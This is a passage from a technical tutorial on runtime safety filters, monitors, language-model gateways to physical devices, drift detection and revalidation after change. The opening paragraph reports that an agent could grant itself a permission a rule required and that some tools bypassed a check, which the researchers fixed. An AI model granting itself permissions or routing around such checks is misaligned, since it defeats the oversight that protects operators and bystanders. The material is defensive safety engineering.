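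Kekatos and colleagues also found ways around their own checks. Three of the agent's tools could put a patient's record in a forbidden location without triggering the spatial check, and the agent could grant itself the permission that a rule required. They fixed both problems, the second by accepting permissions only from someone other than the agent. Anyone installing such a filter needs to test it with every tool that can produce a forbidden effect, because even a correct rule cannot stop an action that isn't checked against it.

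### Simplex: switching to a trusted controller

The *Simplex architecture* pairs an unverified controller with a simpler trusted one, and a decision module switches between them. The module takes as input the measured state and, in some versions, the proposed command. A state is *recoverable* if the trusted controller can keep the system safe from that state onward. The module lets the unverified controller act only if the system will still be in a recoverable state at the next decision.

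Suppose a learned policy controls the inlet valve of the water tank from the first section. The fallback is to shut the valve, which lets in up to 6 cm more water, so any level below 94 cm is recoverable. Allowing 2 cm for the rise before the next reading and 1 cm for sensor error, the policy can keep control only while the reading is below

94 − 2 − 1 = 91 cm

*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes this common way of setting the switch, which subtracts the largest possible change in one time step. The tank stays safe no matter how bad the policy is, because the proof depends only on the decision module, the fallback and the plant.

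Some aircraft have a fallback of this kind. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the automatic ground-collision avoidance system Auto GCAS, whose fallback is a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

The module also needs a rule for returning control to the policy. If the policy regains control of the valve as soon as the reading drops below 91, the two controllers may alternate every few seconds. Waiting until the reading is below 85 would prevent this.

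Simplex fails if the engineer has misjudged which states are recoverable, for example because the valve has slowed with age. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the decision module and the trusted controller to run in every cycle, so an operating-system crash that stops either one removes the protection.

Sometimes nobody can verify a fallback controller in advance. For these cases, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) requires each new command to come with a sequence of later commands that would keep the system safe permanently. For a car, this could be "drive on for one step, then brake to a standstill". A decision module checks the whole sequence and stores it if it passes. If the next proposal fails the check, the car follows the rest of the stored sequence. This method needs an initial safe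 sequence and a correct decision module, but the programs that propose the sequences can be wrong.

### Shields: removing the dangerous options

A *shield* lets the policy choose actions but removes any action after which safety could no longer be guaranteed. It takes the current state and the available actions as inputs and uses a table computed in advance.

The car in the repair example, which can coast or brake at each step, shows how to compute the table.

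1. Mark every state in which the car has hit the wall.
2. Mark every state in which both actions can lead to a marked state, such as 1 metre from the wall at speed 2.
3. Repeat the second step until there is nothing new to mark.

The shield permits an action only if every state it could lead to is unmarked. At 6 metres and speed 3, it permits only braking, the same action ReachECO chose. At 4 metres and speed 2, the policy can choose either action, because braking will still stop the car in time even if it coasts to 2 metres.

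If the road might be icy, braking has several possible outcomes, and the shield must allow for all of them. It fails when its model leaves one out. If a car slides into a marked state, no action passes the test, so the shield needs a fallback, such as full braking to reduce the impact. The table can also become too large when there are many state variables.

### Control barrier functions: changing the command as little as possible

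A *control barrier function* suits commands that can take any value in a range, such as speed. As in the proofs of learned policies, a function h is at least zero in the states the system may visit. The filter keeps it there by limiting how fast h can fall:

rate at which h falls ≤ γh

where γ is a positive constant. As h approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may fall.

Suppose a robot is driving towards a wall and h is its distance d from the wall. The rate at which h falls is the robot's speed v, so with γ = 0.5 per second the constraint is

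v ≤ 0.5d

The filter receives the distance and the commanded speed, and picks the permitted speed closest to the command. If the controller asks for 1.5 m/s, the filter responds as follows:

| Distance | Highest permitted speed | Speed sent to the motor |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 2 m | 1 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1 m | 0.5 m/s | 0.5 m/s |

The robot slows down gradually, whereas Simplex would have switched abruptly to a different controller.

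This filter assumes that the robot can change speed instantly. Suppose it can actually brake at no more than 2 m/s², and someone puts a box 2 metres in front of it while it is moving at 3 m/s. The filter orders 1 m/s, but even with the brakes fully on, stopping takes

v² / (2 × 2) = 9/4 = 2.25 m

and the robot hits the box. The rule can fail without any surprise too. At 20 metres from the wall it permits 10 m/s, a speed from which the robot needs 25 metres to stop.

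A better choice is h = d − v²/4, the distance that would remain after an emergency stop. The command is now an acceleration a, and h falls at a rate of v + va/2. With γ = 1 per second, the constraint becomes

a ≤ 2h/v − 2

At 3 m/s and 6 metres from the wall, h is 3.75 and the robot may accelerate at up to 0.5 m/s². At 3 metres, h is 0.75 and the robot must brake at 1.5 m/s² or more. As long as h is at least zero, the filter never requires more than the 2 m/s² that the brakes can provide. On a wet floor that halves the braking, stopping from 3 m/s takes 4.5 metres and the guarantee no longer holds.

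### Checking that the plant still matches the proof

Every filter above relies on a model of the plant. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method for checking, while the system runs, that its behaviour still fits the verified model.

Their example is also a water tank, but its controller can choose the flow f, from draining at 1 unit a second to filling. The tank's maximum level is m, its current level is x, and the controller runs at least every ε seconds. The verified model allows any flow that cannot overfill the tank before the next decision:

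−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε

Suppose m is 10 and ε is one second. ModelPlex produces three monitors:

- The *controller monitor* checks each command before it reaches the valve. At a level of 9.5, it refuses a flow of 0.8 because the limit is 0.5.
- The *model monitor* checks that the level has changed as predicted. From a level of 9, a flow of 0.5 for one second should give 9.5. A reading of 9.8 could mean that there is a second inlet pipe missing from the model.
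- The *prediction monitor* checks whether a limited deviation from the model could make the next state unsafe. If the level might rise 0.1 more than predicted, a flow of 0.5 at 9.5 could raise it to 10.1, so the fallback takes over.

A monitor that only checks for a level above 10 would be no use, because the tank would already have overflowed. ModelPlex derives its monitors from the model by formal proof, which prevents some easy mistakes. For example, the model resets a timer to zero in each cycle, so an engineer writing a monitor by hand might check that the timer equals zero. That check would fail because the timer will have advanced by the time the monitor reads it. The model monitor also needs some tolerance, because real flow never exactly matches the model.

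According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), a ModelPlex monitor checks the whole model, while a Simplex monitor checks only the safety of the controls. But no monitor can guarantee safety if the plant can deviate from the model without limit. A fallback can also come too late, so *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) limits its recovery guarantee to actions that the system can still discard or undo, such as a command that has not yet reached a valve.

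### Checking packets as they cross the network

A network can also behave differently from its verified model, for instance because of a bug in a switch. *Hydra* (Renganathan, Rubin and colleagues, 2023) presents a system that checks every packet inside the network's programmable switches.

In Hydra, an operator writes a short program with three parts, which run at the first switch a packet reaches, at every switch, and at the last switch. To keep two customers' traffic apart, the first switch looks up which customer owns the port where the packet entered and attaches that customer's number to the packet. The last switch looks up who owns the exit port and drops the packet if the numbers differ. Because the packet's path ends at the last switch, Hydra can check there whether the packet satisfied a rule, even one containing "eventually".

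The checking program is separate from the code that forwards packets, so the same bug is unlikely to affect both. Both can still be wrong if someone enters the wrong owner for a port.

Renganathan and colleagues used Hydra to confirm a known bug in Aether, a private mobile-network platform. An operator allowed phones to use port 81 and later widened the rule to ports 81 and 82. When a second phone connected, the controller installed the new rule in a table that all phones shared. The first phone's packets now matched this rule, but the controller had not given that phone permission under it. Hydra reported that the switch was dropping traffic it should have allowed.

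Hydra's checks caused no measurable delay in tests at about 20 gigabits a second, far below the switches' capacity. The most demanding check raised the use of packet-header memory from 45 to 52 per cent. Hydra cannot check a packet lost on a broken link, because it never reaches another switch.

### Gateways between language models and devices

Language models respond too slowly to steer equipment directly. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (Du and Chan, 2026) recommends that the model adjust goals and limits every few seconds or minutes while a fast, verified controller runs the plant. If the model fails to respond, the controller keeps its previous settings, which may no longer be suitable.

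A *typed gateway* accepts only commands from a fixed list, with values of the right type and within set ranges. For the hot-water vessel, set_temperature might take a number from 20 to 75. The gateway would then refuse 95 and "quite hot". *SafeOrchestrate* (2026) converts descriptions of devices into such commands and checks constraints before running the commands.

Anthropic has given a first group of laboratories and manufacturers a preview of its Model Hardware Standard, which lets AI agents operate equipment through drivers with simple "read" and "write" commands. Each driver produces a file that lists what the agent can adjust and which limits the driver will enforce, such as a robot arm's maximum speed. Users supply some of the device information in ordinary language, so they need to check that the resulting limits are right. Anthropic acknowledges that its model Claude still needs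 expert help with physical problems. For example, when protein samples foamed, researchers had to steer Claude away from treating the errors as software bugs.

A valid command may still fail to have its intended effect. *ADF-EA* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives each device function a contract that states when an agent may use it, what it should achieve, what evidence would confirm this, and what to do after an interruption. Suppose an agent has to put an object in a cabinet and close the door. If the robot reports success but no sensor confirms that the object is inside, ADF-EA looks for more evidence before it permits another attempt. If the door swings shut before the robot has placed the object, the agent may open it again. Checking the result before a retry would matter even more for a command such as "dispense 5 ml of acid", since repeating it after a lost reply could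 double the dose.

In simulations, ADF-EA completed all 14 tasks it was supposed to complete and issued no forbidden commands. In another test, it completed all 50 permitted tasks and blocked 50 calls to unavailable devices that agents had made when connected directly.

An approved command can leave important details unspecified. For example, a robot told to go to the storeroom might choose a route through a restricted area. *GARV* (2026) checks every route the robot is allowed to choose and either certifies them all or returns one that breaks a rule.

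Checks before an action cannot catch problems that develop while it is under way. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tests a system that checks a simulated robot's actions both before and during execution. Over 1,000 trials, it intercepted 96.2 per cent of unauthorised actions, about as many as other systems that check beforehand. When conditions changed during an action, the robot always continued unsafely without checks during execution, and did so 22.2 per cent of the time with them. That failure rate is still far too high for a robot working near people, which would also need a filter that has been proved safe.

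### What to measure

Before relying on a filter, an engineer should ask for four measurements, taken on the hardware that will run it:

| Measurement | How to obtain it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Detection delay | Introduce faults at known times and record the longest delay before the command changes | At 3 m/s, each 0.1 seconds uses up 0.3 metres |
| Missed violations | Attempt every kind of violation through every available tool | Even if none of nine attempts succeeds, the true rate could be as high as 30 per cent |
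| Needless interventions | Replay normal, safe operation and count the changed commands | One in 10,000 checks, at ten checks a second, is 3.6 an hour |
| Computing time | Record the longest time, not just the average | A check that averages 2 ms but sometimes takes 15 ms will miss a 10 ms deadline |

The third measurement depends on the controller as well as the filter. The framework by Kekatos and colleagues refused none of the legitimate missions in their prepared tests. When a small language model did the planning, the framework refused an average of 4.6 actions per ordinary mission, although the model could then try something else.

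The engineer should also measure how often the system completes its work. In another experiment, Kekatos and colleagues used a simulated planner that did not know the rules. Adding the framework cut the share of missions that broke a rule from 77 per cent to zero, but the share of successful deliveries also fell, from 100 to 85 per cent. The failed missions had no permitted destination within reach, so refusing them was correct.

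### Sensor errors, conflicting filters and unsafe fallbacks

Filters can allow for ordinary sensor error by adding a margin. If the robot's distance reading can be 0.2 metres too high and the filter takes 0.1 seconds to respond, at 3 m/s the robot needs 2.25 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 2.75 metres to stop. Sensor error can also prevent a monitor from reaching a verdict, as when the vessel's thermometer reads just under the limit. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds verdicts for such cases, including one for cases that no later observation could settle. Zheng and colleagues also want components to report "unknown" when their inputs are unreliable, so that the rest of the system doesn't treat a guess as a fact.

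A stuck sensor is more dangerous because its readings can look normal. If the float in the original tank sticks at 60 cm, the Simplex module will leave the learned policy in control while the tank overflows. A model monitor might not detect the fault either, because the inflow can be anything from 0 to 2 cm a second and a constant level is consistent with no inflow. A flow meter on the inlet would reveal the contradiction.

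Two filters that are each correct can still conflict. Suppose one limits a robot to 1 m/s because of a wall ahead, and another requires at least 1.2 m/s because a heavy cart is approaching from behind. If the filters run one after the other, the second overrides the first, so their order determines which constraint the robot breaks. The engineer should combine the constraints in one calculation and check before release that every state the system can reach has a command that satisfies them all. If any state has no such command, the owner has to decide which constraint takes priority, or change the system so that the conflict cannot arise.

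The fallback needs the same scrutiny as the controller it replaces. Stopping is often a good choice for a factory robot, but not if the robot is blocking a fire exit. Shutting the tank's valve prevents an overflow, but could leave the building without water during a fire if the tank supplies a sprinkler system. Engineers should test the fallback from the states in which it will take over, since these tend to be the difficult ones.

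They should also check what the fallback shares with the system it protects. *PhyAgentOS* (2026) watches for regular signals from the robot's control software, so it can react if a component stops running, and relies on limits built into the device as a last defence. The tank could have a separate float switch at 93 cm, wired directly to a second valve that shuts within three seconds. At most 6 cm more water could then enter, even if the level sensor, the learned policy and the safety filter all failed.

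## Deciding when to check again or generate again

A verdict is no longer valid once anything it depended on changes. The artefact may still be safe, but there is no current evidence of that until someone checks it again. Approvals of single commands can expire within seconds, but the changes in this section usually take days or years, such as a valve wearing, a company opening another office, or a developer fixing a bug in a verifier.

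*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a survey of systems that generate documents, software and other artefacts, recommends cancelling all the evidence and approvals that a change affects, then rechecking only those. Regenerating everything would also remove stale evidence, but it would discard accepted work and repeat checks that the change did not affect.

### Recording what a verdict depends on

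To match a change to the right verdicts, engineers need a record of what each verdict relied on. These are records for the water tank from the first section, with invented version numbers:

| Verdict | Artefact | Specification | Model and assumptions | Verifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved: never overflows | program 3fa2 | overflow, v2 | inflow at most 2 cm/s; sensor error at most 1 cm; valve shuts within 3 s | 5.1 | not needed |
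| Proved: refills within ten minutes | program 3fa2 | refill, v1 | inflow at least 0.2 cm/s while the valve is open | 5.1 | not needed |
| Measured: 80% of first drafts pass both checks | 50 sample programs | both of the above | all of the above | 5.1 | language model 7.0 |

If the valve starts taking four seconds to shut, the first and third verdicts lapse because both assume it shuts within three. The refill proof does not use that assumption, so it remains valid. The artefact column contains the program's fingerprint, so any edit to the program shows up as a mismatch.

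Such a record is misleading if it omits a dependency. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Which Archived Results Survive a Rule Change?*, tested this on a four-step workflow with one step that approved results under a set of rules. They used Make, a common tool that reruns a step when an input file has a newer date than the output. When they left the approval rules off the list of inputs, Make missed all four ordinary edits to the rules. With the rules on the list, it handled all four, but it failed in three out of four cases where the edited file kept its old date, which can happen when someone restores it from a backup.

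Comparing the files' contents instead of their dates gave correct and current results in all 24 scenarios and took 45 steps, compared with 96 for redoing everything. Liu and colleagues designed the scenarios to provoke these faults, so the counts don't measure how common the faults are. The workflow also handled research decisions rather than machinery.

### What each change invalidates

The last column of this table gives the least work that would restore the evidence:

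| Trigger | Evidence that lapses | Least sufficient response |
|---|---|---|
| Someone edits the configuration | Verdicts that depend on the edited part, or all of them if nobody can tell which do | Recheck those specifications on the new version |
| The topology or equipment changes | Verdicts based on the old network map or plant model | Update the model and recheck the same artefact |
| The owner adds a constraint | No existing proof, only the claim that the checks cover every constraint | Check the artefact against the new specification, and look for conflicts with the old ones |
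| A monitor raises an alarm | Nothing until someone finds the cause | Keep the fallback active and replay the event |
| A plant assumption turns out to be false | Every verdict that lists the assumption | Use the fallback, then repair the plant or recheck with a weaker assumption |
| A safety margin shrinks | Nothing while the assumption still holds | Recheck in advance with a worse value |
| A developer fixes a verifier bug | Verdicts that the bug could have affected | Rerun them with the corrected version |
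| A provider updates the generator | Measured error rates, but no proofs | Measure the rates again before relying on them |

An alarm about a specification that the verifier has proved deserves particular attention. If the violation is real, either the device is running a different program from the one verified, the model or an assumption is wrong, or the verifier has a bug. Other verdicts may depend on the same faulty part, so restarting the equipment without finding the cause leaves those verdicts in doubt.

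Verifier updates are easy to overlook because the artefact and its specification stay the same. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which discusses hardware design, warns that a tool update can invalidate a result that looks identical. When an update fixes a bug, the engineer needs to know which earlier results the bug affected. For example, if the old version ignored jump instructions, its proofs about programs without jumps are still valid.

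### Why a new generator leaves old proofs intact

If a provider replaces the language model that wrote the tank program, the overflow proof still holds, because program 3fa2 has not changed and the proof does not depend on which model generated it. Regenerating the program just because a better model exists would replace a proved program with an unproved one.

Error rates, by contrast, describe the generator. The share of accepted programs that are faulty depends on how much of the generator's output is correct, as in the earlier test-suite example, so a new model can change that share even if the tests stay the same. An organisation that relies on those tests therefore has to measure the new version's error rate before using its output. The existing evidence still applies to programs that the old version wrote.

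If a language model issues commands while the plant runs, each command is a new artefact and needs its own check. Any failure rate measured for those commands no longer applies once the model changes. Providers sometimes update a model without changing its name, so engineers should record the exact version where they can, and otherwise rerun a fixed set of tasks regularly to detect changes.

### Detecting gradual drift

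The tank's valve normally shuts in 2.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.1 seconds. Wear raises the average to 2.55 seconds. This is well within the 3 seconds that the proof assumes, and a single reading of 2.55 could easily be chance. A *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, detects this drift by adding up small deviations.

The first step is to convert each reading into a *residual*, its distance from the expected value in standard deviations:

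r = (closing time − 2.4) / 0.1

After each reading, the monitor updates a running sum S, which starts at zero:

S = max(0, previous S + r − k)

The *slack* k keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum S, and the monitor raises an alarm when S reaches a limit h. With k = 0.5 and h = 4, a closing time of 2.55 seconds gives a residual of 1.5 and adds 1 to S. Starting from 0, four such readings in a row bring S to 4 and trigger the alarm.

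A higher limit gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The false-alarm figures below assume that the valve is healthy, that its residuals are independent and follow a bell curve, and that it shuts 20 times a day:

| Limit h | Readings until the alarm, if every residual is 1.5 | Average readings between false alarms | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | about 120 | 6 days |
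| 4 | 4 | about 340 | 17 days |
| 5 | 5 | about 930 | 7 weeks |
| 8 | 8 | about 19,000 | 2.6 years |

For slow wear, waiting for four more readings takes only a few hours, so a limit of 8 is reasonable. For a fault that could cause an overflow the same day, a false alarm every few weeks may be acceptable. A larger slack also reduces false alarms, but the monitor takes much longer to detect small drifts.

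When the alarm sounds, the engineer can rerun the proof with a slower valve to find out how much margin remains. At 3.4 seconds, the water stays below 91 + 2 + 6.8 = 99.8 cm, so the program is still safe. At 3.5 seconds, the bound reaches the rim. The engineer has time to order a new valve and does not need a new program.

*Conformal* methods avoid the assumption of a bell curve by ranking each reading among the earlier ones. If there are n earlier closing times, then

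p = (1 + number of earlier times at least as long) / (n + 1)

If a new reading is slower than all 99 earlier ones, its p-value is 0.01. When nothing has changed and every order of the readings was equally likely, the chance that the new reading is the slowest is at most 1 per cent, whatever their distribution.

Over thousands of readings, such low values will still turn up by chance. A *conformal test martingale* deals with this by using each reading to bet against the claim that nothing has changed. One version starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1/(2√p) after each reading, so a p of 0.01 multiplies the stake by five and a p of 1 halves it. If the bets start after 99 readings and each of the next three is slower than every reading before it, the stake reaches about 127. For a valve that has not changed, the chance that the stake ever reaches 100 is at most 1 per cent, however long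 the monitor runs. CUSUM has no such limit, since it will eventually raise a false alarm.

The stake tends to shrink while the valve is healthy, so a fault that appears after months of normal operation takes longer to detect. Restarting the bets regularly solves this problem but gives up the lifetime limit on false alarms. The order of the readings may also matter for harmless reasons, such as cold nights that slow the valve, and the method would then raise an alarm even though the valve has no fault.

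### Making a recheck cheap

A typical change leaves most results valid. When Liu and colleagues examined a real switch between two versions of a data-reading program, keeping the old results would have been wrong for only 11 of 312 records. A full recheck would therefore repeat a lot of work, but skipping it is safe only if someone can show which results the change did not affect.

In networks, VeriFlow and differential checking check only the traffic that the change affects. Program verifiers can limit their work in a similar way. *Syntax-driven Incremental Program Verification of Matching Logic Properties* (2026) describes eVolCheck, which stores an over-approximate summary of what each function can do. Suppose the summary of the tank's valve function is "opens only if the reading is below 90". If someone lowers the threshold to 88, the summary still holds, so the verifier doesn't need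 to recheck the rest of the program.

*KAPPA* (2026) applies the same idea to mathematical proofs in statistics papers. When a paper's authors correct a proof but leave the theorem unchanged, results that rely on the theorem need only be recompiled. Zheng and colleagues extend the idea to learned components, where a replacement does not require rechecking the whole system if it meets the same contracts with the components around it.

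Reusing part of a proof requires more care. *Learning to Formulate* (2026) reuses an earlier result about a compiled program only if the formula, checker, specification and solver settings all match. In a history of 59 program versions, its checker proved 45. The other 14 used memory in a way the checker did not support, so it left them unresolved and did not count them as proved.

Some neural network verifiers reuse the way an earlier proof divided the problem into cases. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) covers asking a new question about the same network. If a verifier has shown that two neurons can never both be on for speeds of 20 to 30 metres a second, the same must be true for speeds of 22 to 28, so the verifier can skip that case.

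An assurance case also needs to be checked again after a change. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) first determines which pieces of evidence are still valid, then moves up through the arguments that rely on them.

Working out what can be reused also takes time. Liu and colleagues found that 36 language-model reviews took a median of about 12 minutes. If the dependency check took 15 minutes, skipping a review would have saved time in only four of the 36.

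### Comparing two versions of a controller program

When engineers upgrade a controller, they usually want it to keep doing everything it did before. Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar (2025), in *Verifying Correctness of PLC Software during System Evolution using Model Containment Approach*, check this for sequential function charts, a PLC language that resembles a flowchart. Their tool works as follows:

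1. It translates both versions into *Petri nets*, diagrams in which tokens move between places and which can represent steps running in parallel.
2. It cuts each net at loops and branches, so that a finite number of paths can be combined to describe every run.
3. For each path, it works out the condition for taking the path and the effect on the program's variables.
4. It looks for a path in the new version with the same condition and effect as each old path, joining or merging paths where necessary.

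If every old path has a match, the old program is *contained* in the new one. In the paper's example, a robot arm moves items between conveyors, and the upgrade adds a sensor for a safety guard. When the guard is inactive, the new program locks the arm and sends the items to a waste bin. The tool found a match for every old path and reported the waste-bin path as new.

Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar tested the tool on 80 programs from OSCAT, an open-source library, and compared it with an existing tool called verifAPS:

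| Program type | Average lines | Containment check (s) | verifAPS (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 20 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Simple | 40 | 1.5 | 7.2 |
| Medium | 60 | 3.0 | 11.2 |
| Complex | 90 | 6.1 | 28.3 |

They also introduced three types of fault, and the tool detected them in 1 to 14 seconds on average. verifAPS could not detect one of the types, in which an assignment was moved into a single branch. The tool confirmed containment for nearly 90 per cent of upgrades. It can reject a correct upgrade, for example if someone split a loop in two or replaced a multiplication with additions and shifts, so an engineer has to investigate each rejection. It does not support timers or decimal numbers, which rules out many industrial programs.

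Containment shows that the new program keeps the old behaviour, but a safety proof has to cover everything the new program can do. Bandyopadhyay and Sarkar's claim that a positive answer removes the need for any further testing therefore seems too strong. The waste-bin path could jam the conveyor, for example, and the containment check would not reveal it. To carry a safety proof over, the engineer must show the reverse, that the new program does nothing the old one could not do, or check the new paths separately.

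The tool also ignores variables that appear in only one version. This let it match the old paths despite the new sensor, but might also let it pass an upgrade that deleted a guard sensor.

### Choosing between the old artefact and a new one

If people or equipment are at risk, the fallback should take over before anyone starts analysing the cause. After that, the choice depends on what the recheck shows:

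- *Revalidate* and keep the artefact if it still passes with the current model, assumptions and constraints.
- *Patch* it if the recheck fails and the counterexamples point to one place, such as a missing rule for a new office.
- *Regenerate* it if the change affects most of the design, as when a factory replaces a gripper with a suction arm.
- *Roll back* if the fault arrived with the latest release and the previous version passes a check against current conditions.
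- *Repair the plant* if the artefact is right and the equipment is not. New software that compensates for a worn valve may hide the wear until the valve fails.

Automating these decisions can create a loop of alarms and retraining. Suppose a CUSUM alarm triggers retraining of the tank's learned policy. The new policy keeps the water higher, the extra pressure slows the valve, and the monitor, still calibrated to the old closing times, raises another alarm. To prevent this, engineers should recalibrate the drift monitor after each release. The fixed three-second limit must stay active while the monitor collects new readings. An alarm should also trigger only a recheck, and an artefact should be regenerated only if it fails that recheck.

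A loop can also form between two artefacts. If the approval of each of two routers' configurations depends on the other's exact file, regenerating one configuration cancels the other's approval. A system that responds by regenerating the other configuration will never finish. To prevent this, each approval should depend instead on what the other router guarantees, such as "blocks guests from the management hosts". A new file that gives the same guarantee then leaves the other approval intact. If the guarantees have to change, the engineer should generate both configurations together and check them as a pair.

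In a larger system, engineers can measure how many further regenerations each one triggers on average. If that number is m and is below 1, a single change leads to an average of

1 + m + m² + … = 1 / (1 − m)

regenerations, or five when m is 0.8. At 1 or above, the average has no finite limit. A fixed budget stops the process in either case. Bilal and colleagues include execution budgets among the controls they want for each level of autonomy. When the budget runs out, the last approved version should stay in place if its approval is still valid, and otherwise the fallback should take over until a person has found the cause.

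### What regulators require after a change

Under the EU's AI Act, a high-risk AI system that undergoes a *substantial modification* needs a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the definition, which covers changes that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affect compliance or alter the system's intended purpose. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples. For systems that keep learning in service, the Commission's *Article 43* page sets out an exemption for changes that the provider specified in advance.

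The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the requirements for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws regulate. The European Commission's *AI Act* page includes safety components of critical infrastructure among the sensitive uses. A system already in use before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A document on IPEX, an information exchange for EU parliaments, lists planned guidelines on what counts as a substantial modification.

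Many of the rules that matter for factories are outside the AI Act, because the Omnibus moved machinery to a group of products that most of the Act does not cover directly. The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. That regulation has its own rules on substantial modification. A PLC program written by a language model probably isn't an AI system under the Act, because it performs no inference when it runs, but a learned braking policy probably is.

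In the United States, a medical device manufacturer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, the method for developing and testing them, and their expected benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a plan for an insulin pump might allow retraining on new data if the prediction error stays below a set limit on a reserved test set. Extending the pump's use to young children would fall outside such a plan.

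Functional-safety standards apply whether or not AI wrote the program. Under IEC 61508, engineers must analyse how a proposed change would affect safety, return to the earliest development stage the change affects, and repeat the stages that follow. IEC 61511, the related standard for the process industries, exempts like-for-like replacements from its change procedure. An identical new valve for the tank would be exempt, but one that takes four seconds to shut would not. Impact analysis also favours patching a program over regenerating it, because a patch may change two lines while regeneration may change all of them.
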